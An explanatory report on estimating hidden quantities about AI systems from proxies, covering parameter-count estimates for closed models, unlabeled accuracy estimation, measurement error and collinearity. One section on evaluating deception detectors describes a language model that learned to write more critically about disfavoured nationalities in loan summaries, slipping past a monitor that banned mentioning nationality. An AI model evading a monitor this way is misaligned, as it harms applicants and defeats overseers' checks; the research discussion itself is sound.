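# Inferring unobserved quantities in AI systems from proxy variables, and where the inference fails

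## What a proxy is, and what inference from one assumes

Inference from a proxy means estimating an unobserved quantity, the target, from an observed variable, the proxy, that correlates with it. Climatologists estimate past temperatures from the width of tree rings, and doctors use body mass index in place of body fat. People who study AI systems also use proxies, because much of what they want to know about a system is a trade secret, too expensive to measure, or impossible to observe directly. The correlation between proxy and target need not be causal. It also need not hold everywhere, and most failed inferences come from cases where it doesn't.

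### Three targets and their proxies

Many of the AI systems this report covers are language models, which are neural networks that can answer questions and follow instructions after training on large amounts of text. The companies behind the leading commercial models rarely publish how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a model has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that number from a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. This benchmark has 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum from general knowledge, so to answer correctly it must have stored the year in its parameters. The share of correct answers should therefore rise with the number of parameters.

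Another target is a classifier's accuracy on new data. The developers know how often the classifier was right on their own test data, but the new data come without correct answers. They therefore use the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, as a proxy. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, running a network on new data is enough to compute its confidence but not its accuracy.

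The hardest of the three targets is whether a particular answer is deceptive. One candidate proxy is the model's response to follow-up questions about whether it has just lied. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. Li uses "probes" differently, to mean quiz questions.

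### Which targets ever show themselves

To estimate a target from a proxy, an analyst needs a calibration sample, which is a set of cases where both are available. The analyst fits the relation between proxy and target on that sample, then applies it to cases where only the proxy is available.

Such a sample exists for model size. Li uses 93 models whose developers have released the parameters, so anyone can count them. The closed models also have a definite size, which their developers know. Accuracy on new data has a definite value too, but measuring it requires fresh labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe these as prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, particularly when the data keep changing. Sometimes the outcome itself comes late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual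 Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of loan default, which a lender learns about only months after the decision to lend. Once the true value is known, it can show that the estimate was wrong.

Deception can't be checked in this way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve some end. Labelling an answer as deceptive in this sense requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. They discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured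 applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or it may equally have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities, without any real intent. The summaries look the same either way. Role-play raises a similar doubt, because if a prompt casts the model as a dishonest character, a false statement may be deception or may be compliance with the prompt. Smith and colleagues think such questions are difficult at best, and that for current language models they may have no determinate answer.

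A target of this kind is a latent variable, which nobody ever observes directly and which is defined only through a model of its indicators. General ability, inferred from many test scores, is another example. Researchers do assemble calibration samples for latent variables, but they record a stand-in for the target, such as whether the experimenters told the model to lie. That label is itself a proxy, so a detector that predicts it perfectly is still wrong about the target wherever the two differ. Choosing a simpler target, such as whether the model has said something it believes to be false, doesn't help much, because labeling it still requires knowing what the model believes.

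### Measurement error and reliability

The simplest account of how a proxy relates to its target is an addition:

proxy = target + error

In the classical version the error averages zero and is independent of the target. (Real proxies often come in other units, a quiz score for a parameter count, say, but a change of units does not affect the argument.) Since target and error are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the proxy. Reliability is the target's share of that total:

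reliability = var(target) / (var(target) + var(error))

Suppose the target has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error also has variance 1. Reliability is then 0.5. The slope of the best straight-line prediction of the target from the proxy is also 0.5, because it equals the covariance of the two (1) divided by the variance of the proxy (2). If the proxy reading is 2, the estimate of the target is therefore 1, and the other half of the reading is, on average, error.

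If the error variance rises to 3 while the target's distribution stays the same, the proxy's variance becomes 4 and its reliability drops to 0.25. The estimate from a reading of 2 should then be 0.5, but an analyst who keeps the old fit will still estimate 1.

| | Error variance 1 | Error variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, and slope of the best prediction | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error with the best slope | 0.5 | 0.75 |
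| Mean squared error with the old slope of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bottom right figure is the same as the error from ignoring the proxy and guessing the target's mean every time, because the target's variance is 1. The proxy still carries information about the target, but predictions that use the outdated slope gain nothing from it.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) note that a clinical model can perform worse on new patients when the new hospital follows a different measurement protocol or uses tests from a different manufacturer. Measurement may also change when a validated model goes into routine use. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose a way to quantify the expected loss in performance,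 and illustrate it with body mass index as a predictor of type 2 diabetes. For intensive care, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) recommends testing a model on new measurement practices as well as new patients, since a model that succeeds on one may fail on the other.

Error in a proxy has a related effect when an analyst regresses an outcome on the proxy instead of the target. The slope shrinks towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. In the classical case, the true slope is multiplied by the reliability, so a true slope of 2 and a reliability of 0.5 give an estimate of 1. That estimate is right for predicting the outcome from future proxy readings with the same amount of error, but the analyst needs the slope of 2 to predict what happens if the target itself changes by one unit.

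Measurement error shrinks an estimated slope less when the predictor is a latent variable, such as ideology or political knowledge, as Jerzak and Jessee (2026) show for political science in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*. A latent variable has no natural unit, so researchers impose one, usually by fixing its mean at 0 and its variance at 1, and they rescale their estimates of it in the same way. The rescaling removes the extra variance that error would have added. The slope is then multiplied by 1/√(1 + error variance), which is about 0.71 for an error variance of 1, compared with 0.5 in the classical case. A correction built for the classical case can therefore overshoot. In the paper's applications, the proper correction strengthened some relationships by as much as 50%, but in other cases it may hardly matter.

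Any such correction needs the error variance, which is also unobserved. Jerzak and Jessee estimate it by splitting the indicators into two sets, such as ten test questions into two fives, and scoring each set separately. If the errors in the two halves are independent, close agreement between the scores means the error is small. But suppose a language model declines to answer whenever it is unsure. This lowers its score on both halves, so the halves still agree and the method counts caution as part of ability. High agreement is evidence that the questions measure something in common, but it doesn't show what that is. Adding more proxies helps average out independent error, though proxies that depend strongly on one another (collinearity) make regression coefficients harder to estimate precisely.

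### Three ways for new cases to differ from old ones

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit a model and the data the model is applied to. A shift can do little harm to an estimate or make it useless.

Under covariate shift, some proxy values become more common and others less common, but each value still implies the same thing about the target. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that uses how much customers listen to predict which of them will cancel. If customers in general listen less this month, low readings become more common, but the old relation still holds as long as customers with low readings are as likely to cancel as before.

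Under concept shift, the relation between the proxy and the unobserved quantity changes. Li's comparison of benchmarks gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among 30 models with published parameter counts, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 percentage points per month of release date. Anyone who learned the relation between score and size from one year's models and applied it to the next year's would overestimate their size, because developers had found ways to get better reasoning out of the same number of parameters.

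Extrapolation means applying a fitted relation outside the range of the calibration sample. Li's largest calibration model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and his estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is about 5.3 trillion. Only two calibration models have more than roughly one trillion. The relation may well continue in a straight line above 1.6 trillion, but the sample includes no models that large to test it.

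The rise in error variance from 1 to 3 counts as concept shift on these definitions, even though only the quality of the measurement changed. Leest and colleagues describe the same thing in a data pipeline, where a faulty table join fills in zeros for customers who listen every day. Recorded listening falls just as it would if people had lost interest. The risk associated with true listening is unchanged, but the risk associated with a recorded zero is now much lower. They simulated both the faulty join and a real change in behaviour, and tested how well two standard methods could estimate the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without fresh labels. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift and gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new data. Its average error was 0.01 when behaviour had really changed, compared with 0.12 for assuming that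 performance had stayed the same. After the faulty join, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Optimal transport, which assumes that only the recording has changed, had an error of 0.05 after the faulty join and 0.41 after the change in behaviour. When both happened at once, assuming no change in performance gave a smaller error than either method.

An analyst cannot tell from the proxy readings alone which event has occurred. In the worked example, the proxy's variance doubles from 2 to 4. If the error variance has risen from 1 to 3, the slope should fall to 0.25. If the target has become more variable and the error variance has not changed, the slope should rise to 0.75.

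Garg and colleagues prove that even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs, a model's accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if assumptions about the shift determine how labels relate to inputs in that data. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels relies on some such assumption, stated or not. Training a dedicated estimator does not remove this dependence. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that estimators trained on labelled examples to predict when a language model will be right learn which kinds of training questions were easy, and that this knowledge does not transfer to other questions.

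### Why good predictions do not vouch for a latent variable

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that it is unsafe to judge an inference about a latent variable by how well the model predicts observed data, even though no other check is available. He calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified if no setting does. Given certain technical conditions and unlimited data, the parameters that predict best in a well-specified model are the true ones, but in a mis-specified model it is unclear what a "true" parameter would be.

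Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from part of a quadratic curve. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and accounts for about 94% of the variance in y. For x between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5 and accounts for more than 99%. Neither slope describes the whole curve, and the first line predicts about 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model with too few data points fits the noise. Here, more points from the same range would only make the analyst more confident in the same slope.

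The argument matters more when the model contains a latent variable with a familiar name. Steinhardt imagines inferring how much consumers value various drinks from what they buy. People prefer cold drinks on hot days, but the data do not include the temperature. The fitted model may then attribute the preference to some other variable that correlates with the weather, or it may make all the preferences look vaguer or closer together than they are. It can still predict purchases well in conditions like those of the data, even though the quantity labelled "utility" is inaccurate.

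A commenter under the essay objected that the fault lies in the data, not in mis-specification. In the commenter's view, even a well-specified model can do well on familiar cases and badly on perturbed ones if it was trained on too little data, and latent variables are inferred wrongly because the data are too few or not rich enough to identify them. The commenter added that plentiful data can be insufficiently rich only if the model is mis-specified.

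Some of this seems right, since data from the whole quadratic would show that a line does not fit. But fixing the problem still takes a different model, because the best single line through the whole curve depends on where the points happen to lie. Having too little data is not a counterexample either, because Steinhardt claims only that a well-specified model recovers the truth in the limit of unlimited data. The simple measurement model does look like a counterexample to that claim. If the target and the error are both normally distributed, so that the model is exactly correct, and a million proxy readings have a variance of 2, then a target variance of 1 and an error variance of 1 fit the readings as well as 1.5 and 0.5 do. Steinhardt's technical conditions rule out this case, but it shows that a correct model and plenty of data can still leave the latent quantity undetermined.

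So the objection is a good guide to practice where the target can sometimes be observed. More varied calibration data will reveal a bad model of size or accuracy, because the data include the true values to check it against. For a latent variable, more varied data add indicators but never observations of the target, so the inference still depends on the assumptions.

Steinhardt suggests trusting an inferred value only to the extent that it yields good predictions across many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. He grants that it is unclear how to train a model to do this when the counterfactual cases are missing from the data. Smith and colleagues recommend something similar for deception. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that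 whining opens the door. Watching it whine more times will not show which explanation is right. They propose observing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical and, similarly, manipulating what a language model believes to see whether its answers change.

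## Regression on a single proxy: estimating the size of undisclosed models

Li calibrates his quiz of obscure facts on models whose developers have published their sizes. In the first version of his paper, from April 2026, he estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran his code, corrected what they took to be mistakes, and got about 1.5 trillion. Li has since revised the paper, and his estimate is now about 4.7 trillion. Each estimate comes from a straight line that fits the models of known size fairly well.

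### Why stored facts should track size

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) used controlled datasets of simple facts, such as the capital of a country, to measure how much knowledge language models can store. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a model can already narrow a museum's founding year down to about 500 candidates. Storing the exact year then takes another 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. At 2 bits per parameter, each such year takes up four or five parameters.

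This argument gives a minimum size. A model that stores a certain number of unrelated facts needs at least enough parameters to hold them, but it could have many more that hold something else or nothing. To get an estimate instead of a minimum, Li must assume that closed models use their parameters in about the same way as the open models he calibrates on.

The score should also rise with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. A few facts appear on the web constantly, while a great many appear only once or twice, and models must be much larger to memorise the rarer ones.

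The quiz has seven tiers of 200 questions. Li sorted the questions by running six "landmark" models on them, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. A question belongs to a landmark's tier if that landmark answers it correctly and the next weaker one doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. For example, a first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, a sixth-tier question for the founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan, and a seventh-tier question for the country where Tadekho Hill is.

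Within one tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models get larger. It stays near zero, climbs steeply over some range of sizes, then levels off. The seven curves climb at different sizes, and their average is close to a straight line over a wide range.

### From a score to a parameter count

In the first version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. (Naming a researcher's field correctly without any supporting detail earned half a point.) Li averaged the points within each tier and then averaged the seven tiers, which gives a score A. He had scores for 89 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Ordinary least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared error in A, gave

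A = 0.147 × log10(N) + 0.132

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The logarithm is 0 for a model with one billion parameters, so the line puts that model at 13.2%. Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 points, which puts a model with a trillion parameters at 57.3%.

For a closed model, the analyst knows A but not N, and so solves the equation the other way round:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

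GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 leaves 0.587, and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.993. Ten to that power is about 9,800 (in billions), or 9.8 trillion. The difference from the published 9.7 trillion is due to rounding.

Inverting the regression turns small differences in score into large differences in estimated size. One additional percentage point multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.01/0.147), or about 1.17, and ten points multiply it by almost five.

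An analyst could instead regress log size directly on the score, with no inversion. This shrinks every estimate towards the average of the calibration sample, as in the earlier worked example, where the best estimate from a noisy reading of 2 was 1. The shrinkage factor is R², the share of the variance in scores that the line accounts for, which was 0.917. If the geometric mean size of the calibration models were 30 billion parameters (a made-up figure), direct regression would put GPT-5.5 at about 6 trillion instead of 9.8 trillion. Shrinkage is sensible for a model drawn at random from the same population as the calibration sample, but the flagship products of the largest AI companies clearly aren't drawn that way. Inversion therefore seems the better choice, though it passes any error in the score through to the estimate in full.

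### What the error figures measure

An R² of 0.917 means that scores follow the line closely, but it doesn't directly measure the error in a predicted size. Li estimates that error with leave-one-out validation. He removes one model, refits the line to the other 88, predicts the missing model's size, and repeats this for every model. The median error was a factor of 1.59, with about 69% of predictions within a factor of 2 of the true size and 88% within a factor of 3. Some errors are much larger. In the revised version, the method puts Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion.

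He also gives a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true size of a new model nine times out of ten. Scores in the first version typically fall 4.2 points from the line. If these errors are normally distributed, 90% are smaller than 1.645 times that, or 6.9 points. Dividing 0.069 by the slope of 0.147 converts this to 0.47 powers of ten, a factor of about 3. The interval therefore runs from a third of the estimate to three times it, or from 3.2 to 29 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

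All of these measures depend on models of known size. Leave-one-out validation does not test the line on a model six times larger than any in the sample, as GPT-5.5 is estimated to be. A standard prediction interval widens as the estimate moves away from the centre of the data, but with 89 models it is only a few per cent wider at GPT-5.5's distance, and the formula assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the sample.

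There is reason to doubt that the line keeps the same slope above the calibration range. In the revised fit, tiers three to five account for about 72% of the slope. The largest open models already score up to 97% on tier three, and scores on the next two tiers must also level off eventually. The slope can then hold only if scores on tiers six and seven start rising fast enough to make up the difference. Among the open models, those scores rise by only 7.7 and 2.2 points for each tenfold increase in size. Tier six may well start to climb steeply just above the calibration range, since GPT-5.5 gets 67% of it right, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how large GPT-5.5 is.

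Closed models may also differ from open ones of the same size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.9% in the first version, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 48.2%. Sonnet 4 declined to answer 88% of the tier-five questions, compared with 54% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes most of the gap in scores to greater caution rather than less knowledge. Under the inversion formula, the 6.7-point gap makes Sonnet 4 look just over a third of the size of its predecessor. He therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. That is reasonable for refusals, but other errors can make the estimates too high. For example, GLM models, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can know about as much as typical open models three times their size.

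The choice of calibration sample hides some of this variation. Li excluded open models that refused pathologically often or that later training seemed to have damaged, which reduces the scatter around the regression line. The method still estimates the sizes of closed models with the same problems, but the interval does not account for those problems.

### The re-analysis

The two outside researchers reproduced the published results from the released code and then looked for decisions that affected those results. The most important was that the code replaced every negative tier score with zero, although tier scores could be negative according to the paper.

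Suppose a small model answers 10 of a tier's 200 questions correctly, gets 110 wrong and declines 80. Its score should be (10 − 110)/200, or −0.5, but the code records negative scores as 0. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this floor raises their scores most, which lifts the low end of the fitted line and makes it flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a much larger difference in size.

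The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. In many cases, a question about a computer scientist matched several people with the same name, so a model could give a correct answer about the wrong person.

With the floor and the flagged questions removed, each tenfold increase in size adds about 28 points instead of 14.7. R² falls from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widens from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. The table compares the two sets of estimates for some closed models and some whose size is public.

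| Model | Published size | First version | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5 | none | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |

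The two DeepSeek models give little reason to prefer either line, since both lines come within a factor of 2 of their actual sizes. For the closed models, the lines disagree by factors of about 3 to 7. Kimi K2.5 is more informative because it is one of the largest models of known size. The original line overestimates its size threefold, and the corrected line underestimates it by about a third. This favours the correction, but Kimi K2.5 is only one model, and its tier-five score is too high by construction because it is the landmark for that tier.

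The researchers took the size of the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to small choices for anyone to rely on its estimates for the largest models. They didn't present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5, and their interval runs from about 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

### Choosing a scoring rule by its fit

The paper's author accepted the criticism. He replied with a table of estimates under different scoring rules and explained that he had chosen his settings by maximising R² on the open models. He also conceded that he should have published a range instead of single numbers, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

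His table varies the penalty for a wrong answer, the floor and the calibration sample. One version of the sample includes only mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Many people believe the leading closed models are of this kind. The estimates below are for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, which is why the published settings (a penalty of 1 with a floor) give 8.8 trillion rather than 9.7.

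| Penalty | Floor | R², all 89 models | Estimate | R², 37 mixture-of-experts models | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 0.777 | 8.4 trillion |
| 0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 0.826 | 4.2 trillion |
| 1 | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 0.792 | 7.8 trillion |
| 1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 0.802 | 2.6 trillion |

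The estimates range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Even the comparison between companies changes. GPT-5.5 comes out more than four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 with no penalty and all 89 models, but the same size with the full penalty and no floor.

R² can't show which row is right. It measures how closely scores follow a line among the open models, and several rules fit those models about equally well but give very different estimates beyond the range of those models. In the revised paper, Li refitted the line on a cleaned set of questions. A penalty of 0.5 with a floor gave an R² of 0.935 and an estimate of 4.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, while a penalty of 0.25 without a floor gave 0.931 and 3.0 trillion. The 0.004 difference in R² is too small to favor either estimate.

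The preferred rule also depends on which models are in the sample. With all 89 models, the regression with the highest R² in the table uses a floor and gives an estimate of 8.3 trillion. With only the mixture-of-experts models, the regression with the highest R² uses no floor and gives an estimate of 4.2 trillion.

A better test would imitate the actual task. An analyst could fit each scoring rule to models below, say, 100 billion parameters and see which best predicts the size of models above 500 billion. This would expose a rule whose scores depart from the fitted line at large sizes, but it would not show whether closed models follow the same line as open ones.

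A commenter on the re-analysis defended the floor, arguing that any scoring formula is arbitrary, so removing the floor isn't more correct, and that removing it makes the method much worse at predicting known sizes. Much of this argument is sound. A negative tier score partly reflects a model's willingness to guess, which varies by company. When Google's smaller Gemma models fail a question in the hardest tiers, they give a wrong answer instead of declining 89–97% of the time, whereas Claude models average 11%. The floor discards some of that variation, which has little to do with size. A poor fit among known models is also a good reason to distrust the estimate of 1.5 trillion.

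This doesn't show that 9.7 trillion is any better. The loss of fit also depends on the smaller models. Among the mixture-of-experts models, which are mostly large, removing the floor raises R² at both penalties. So the floor seems to improve the fit for the small models, at the opposite end of the line from GPT-5.5.

In the revision, Li drops the penalty because a simpler rule leaves fewer settings to choose. Tier scores can then no longer be negative, so the floor has no effect. The new line has an R² of 0.910 on 93 models and gives GPT-5.5 a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. But refusals now score the same as wrong answers, so cautious models look small. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 comes out at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li doesn't think the models are shrinking, and notes that the later ones refuse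 far more often.

### What survived

The linear relation between the score and the logarithm of size held up in every check the two researchers ran, although with more scatter than the first version reported. Every check also supported the finding that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its score better than its active parameters, the ones it uses at any one time. The first version gives R² values of 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active parameters. The researchers noted that this overstates the difference, because the active counts cluster between about 10 and 40 billion, and R² tends to be low when the sizes in a sample are close together. The median errors in leave-one-out validation were much closer, at a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters.

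Factual recall at a fixed size also shows no detectable improvement over time. Other researchers have proposed a "densing law", in which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points per month. Li added release dates to the regression for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 and found a rise of 0.13 points per month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The two researchers had already tested the first version's near-zero estimate by allowing for differences between companies and model families, and by leaving out the open landmark models. The trend stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero in every test.

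This makes the quiz a much better proxy for size than GPQA Diamond, because a line fitted to older models should go out of date much more slowly. But the data don't rule out a rise of 0.33 points per month, which would add 8 points over two years, enough to inflate a size estimate more than threefold. One reader of the re-analysis pointed out that developers may see little commercial value in having their models memorise very obscure facts. If they stop training for this, the method will instead underestimate the size of their newer models.

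## Several overlapping proxies: what collinearity does to a regression

Li gives his seven tier scores equal weights. An analyst could instead use regression to fit a weight for each tier, or add scores from other benchmarks. But a model that scores high on tier three usually scores high on tier four too, so the two scores provide largely the same information. This collinearity can make the fitted weights unreliable even when the regression predicts well.

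### Why the weights become unstable

Multiple regression estimates the target as a weighted sum of the proxies. Let X be a table with one row for each calibration case and one column for each proxy, and let y be the column of known target values. If every variable has a mean of zero, the weights with the smallest total squared error are

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here Xᵀy measures how each proxy varies with the target, and XᵀX measures how the proxies vary with one another. If one column is an exact linear combination of the others, XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. If a column is almost such a combination, the inverse exists but has very large entries, so small changes in the data cause large changes in b.

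The case of two proxies shows this most clearly. Scale both proxies and the target to a variance of 1. Let r be the correlation between the proxies, and let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the target. The formula then becomes

b₁ = (c₁ − r·c₂) / (1 − r²) and b₂ = (c₂ − r·c₁) / (1 − r²)

Suppose r is 0.99 and both proxies correlate with the target at 0.80. The regression gives each a weight of 0.40. If the correlations in another sample are 0.81 and 0.79, the weights become 1.40 and −0.60. A higher value of the second proxy now seems to indicate a lower value of the target, although the two still correlate at 0.79.

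The sum of the weights is 0.80 both times. The data determine this sum well because the two proxies nearly always rise and fall together. For the same reason, only the few cases where the proxies disagree can be used to estimate the split between them, so that estimate is poor.

The usual measure of this instability is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one proxy's variance that the other proxies account for. It is the factor by which correlation with the other proxies multiplies the variance of that proxy's estimated weight. With only two proxies, R² is r², the square of the correlation between them.

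| Correlation between two proxies | Variance inflation factor | Standard error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

The variance of a weight is also inversely proportional to the number of calibration cases. At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst therefore needs about 50 times as many cases to estimate a weight as precisely as with uncorrelated proxies. At that correlation, Li would need about 4,600 models of known size beyond the 93 he has, which is more than anyone could find.

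Checking the proxies in pairs can miss collinearity. Suppose an analyst includes ten independent test scores of equal variance and their total in a regression. Each score correlates with the total at only 0.32, which looks harmless. But the ten scores together determine the total exactly, so regressing the total on them gives an R² of 1, and the total's variance inflation factor is infinite.

### When the correlations change

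Suppose the target equals proxy 1, so proxy 2 adds no information about the target once proxy 1 is known. The two proxies correlate at 0.99, and each has a variance of 1. The correct regression weights are 1 for proxy 1 and 0 for proxy 2.

Least squares would find those weights if the calibration labels were exact, but labels usually contain some error. With 50 cases and label errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each weight is about 0.5. A fit could then easily give each proxy a weight of one half, which is about one standard error from the true value.

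The prediction from this fit is off by half the difference between the two proxies, so its mean squared error is

¼ × 2(1 − r) = (1 − r)/2

In the calibration data this comes to 0.005, or half a per cent of the target's variance. A test on similar cases would give the analyst no reason to worry. Suppose that in new data each proxy has the same mean and variance, but the two are uncorrelated. The error rises a hundredfold to 0.5, half of what the analyst would get by ignoring both proxies and guessing the mean.

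Collinearity does little harm to prediction while the proxies stay correlated, because the way the regression splits the weight between them hardly affects the result. If the proxies stop moving together, the split starts to matter, and predictions can become much less accurate.

Strictly, this is a covariate shift, since the target still equals proxy 1, and a regression with the right weights would be unaffected. But the half-and-half fit was accurate only when the proxies agreed, and in some of the new cases they don't. A reading of 1 on the first proxy and −1 on the second is within the calibration range of each, but the calibration sample contains nothing like that combination, so the analyst is extrapolating. This shift can be detected without labels by computing the correlation between the proxies in a batch of new readings.

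Dropping one of the proxies is risky because, with noisy labels, the calibration data may not show which one to keep. If the analyst keeps proxy 1, the error is zero in both settings. If the analyst keeps proxy 2, its best weight is 0.99 and the error is 0.02 in the calibration data, but the error rises to 1.98 when the correlation disappears, about twice the error from guessing the mean. Weighting the proxies equally at least avoids the worst outcome.

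### Simulations from ecology

Ecologists face this problem when they use data from today's climate to predict what will live in a warmer one. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2012), in *Collinearity*, imagine a region where rainfall limits plant growth and warmer places are also drier. A regression may assign some of rainfall's effect to temperature. If the climate then warms with no change in rainfall, that model will predict a change in plant growth that doesn't happen.

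To see which statistical methods handle collinearity best, they generated 4,000 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 predictors. Twenty predictors formed four clusters of five, with correlations only inside each cluster, and the last was independent of the rest. The outcome was random noise plus one of five formulas, which ranged from a single linear term to two curved terms and an interaction. The strength of the collinearity varied across eight levels.

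The comparison covered 23 methods. Some were ordinary regressions, and some first removed predictors, for instance by keeping only one of any pair whose correlation exceeded a threshold. Others replaced the predictors with principal components or similar combinations, penalised large weights, or used machine-learning techniques such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The comparison then tested each fitted model on five kinds of new data, in which the correlations between predictors were the same as in training, slightly stronger, slightly weaker, weaker only among high values, or absent.

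Most methods predicted well when the correlations stayed the same or changed only slightly. When the correlations vanished or changed unevenly, every method lost accuracy, and errors grew substantially and became much more variable, especially if the training data had been highly collinear. Only a reference model that already had the correct formula, and just needed to estimate its coefficients, stayed close to perfect. This agrees with the two-proxy example, where anyone who knew that the target was proxy 1 would have had no trouble predicting it.

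Methods designed for collinearity did no better overall than simpler ones. Dropping one predictor from each highly correlated pair worked surprisingly well, as did ridge regression. Dormann and colleagues warn that their design may have favored dropping predictors. In four of the five formulas, no more than one predictor in any cluster affected the outcome, so a method that kept one from each cluster lost little. In real data, correlated predictors may both affect the outcome. For example, warmth speeds up a caterpillar's growth directly and also makes its food plant grow faster.

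The results supported a common rule of thumb that collinearity begins to severely distort estimates and predictions when the correlation between two predictors exceeds 0.7. Another common rule is much looser and tolerates a variance inflation factor of up to 10, which for two proxies means a correlation of about 0.95. A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of only about 2. The simulations don't establish the exact cutoff, though. Dropping predictors with correlations above 0.4 gave nearly the same results as using a cutoff of 0.7, because correlations within the clusters were usually far higher than either.

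Dormann and colleagues left open how much change in the correlations a forecast can tolerate. Chen, Liang and Feng tried to measure this in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*. They trained linear regressions and random forests on simulated data at three levels of collinearity. In the test data, they then varied the correlation between two predictors from −0.9 to 0.9, and separately varied how far the predictors' values shifted beyond their training range, which they call "predictor novelty".

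Prediction errors doubled when the correlation had changed by more than 0.9, or when the predictors had increased by 0.4 on the paper's scale. Once the test data were far enough from the training data, that distance affected errors more than the change in correlation did. Over much of the range, a change in correlation added less error when the predictor values were already far from those in the training data.

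Random forests did worse than linear regression. A forest gives the same prediction for every value beyond its training range, so it can't extend a trend. But the comparison favours regression, because the simulated outcome followed a formula that the regression could represent exactly.

I would not treat 0.9 as a general safety margin.

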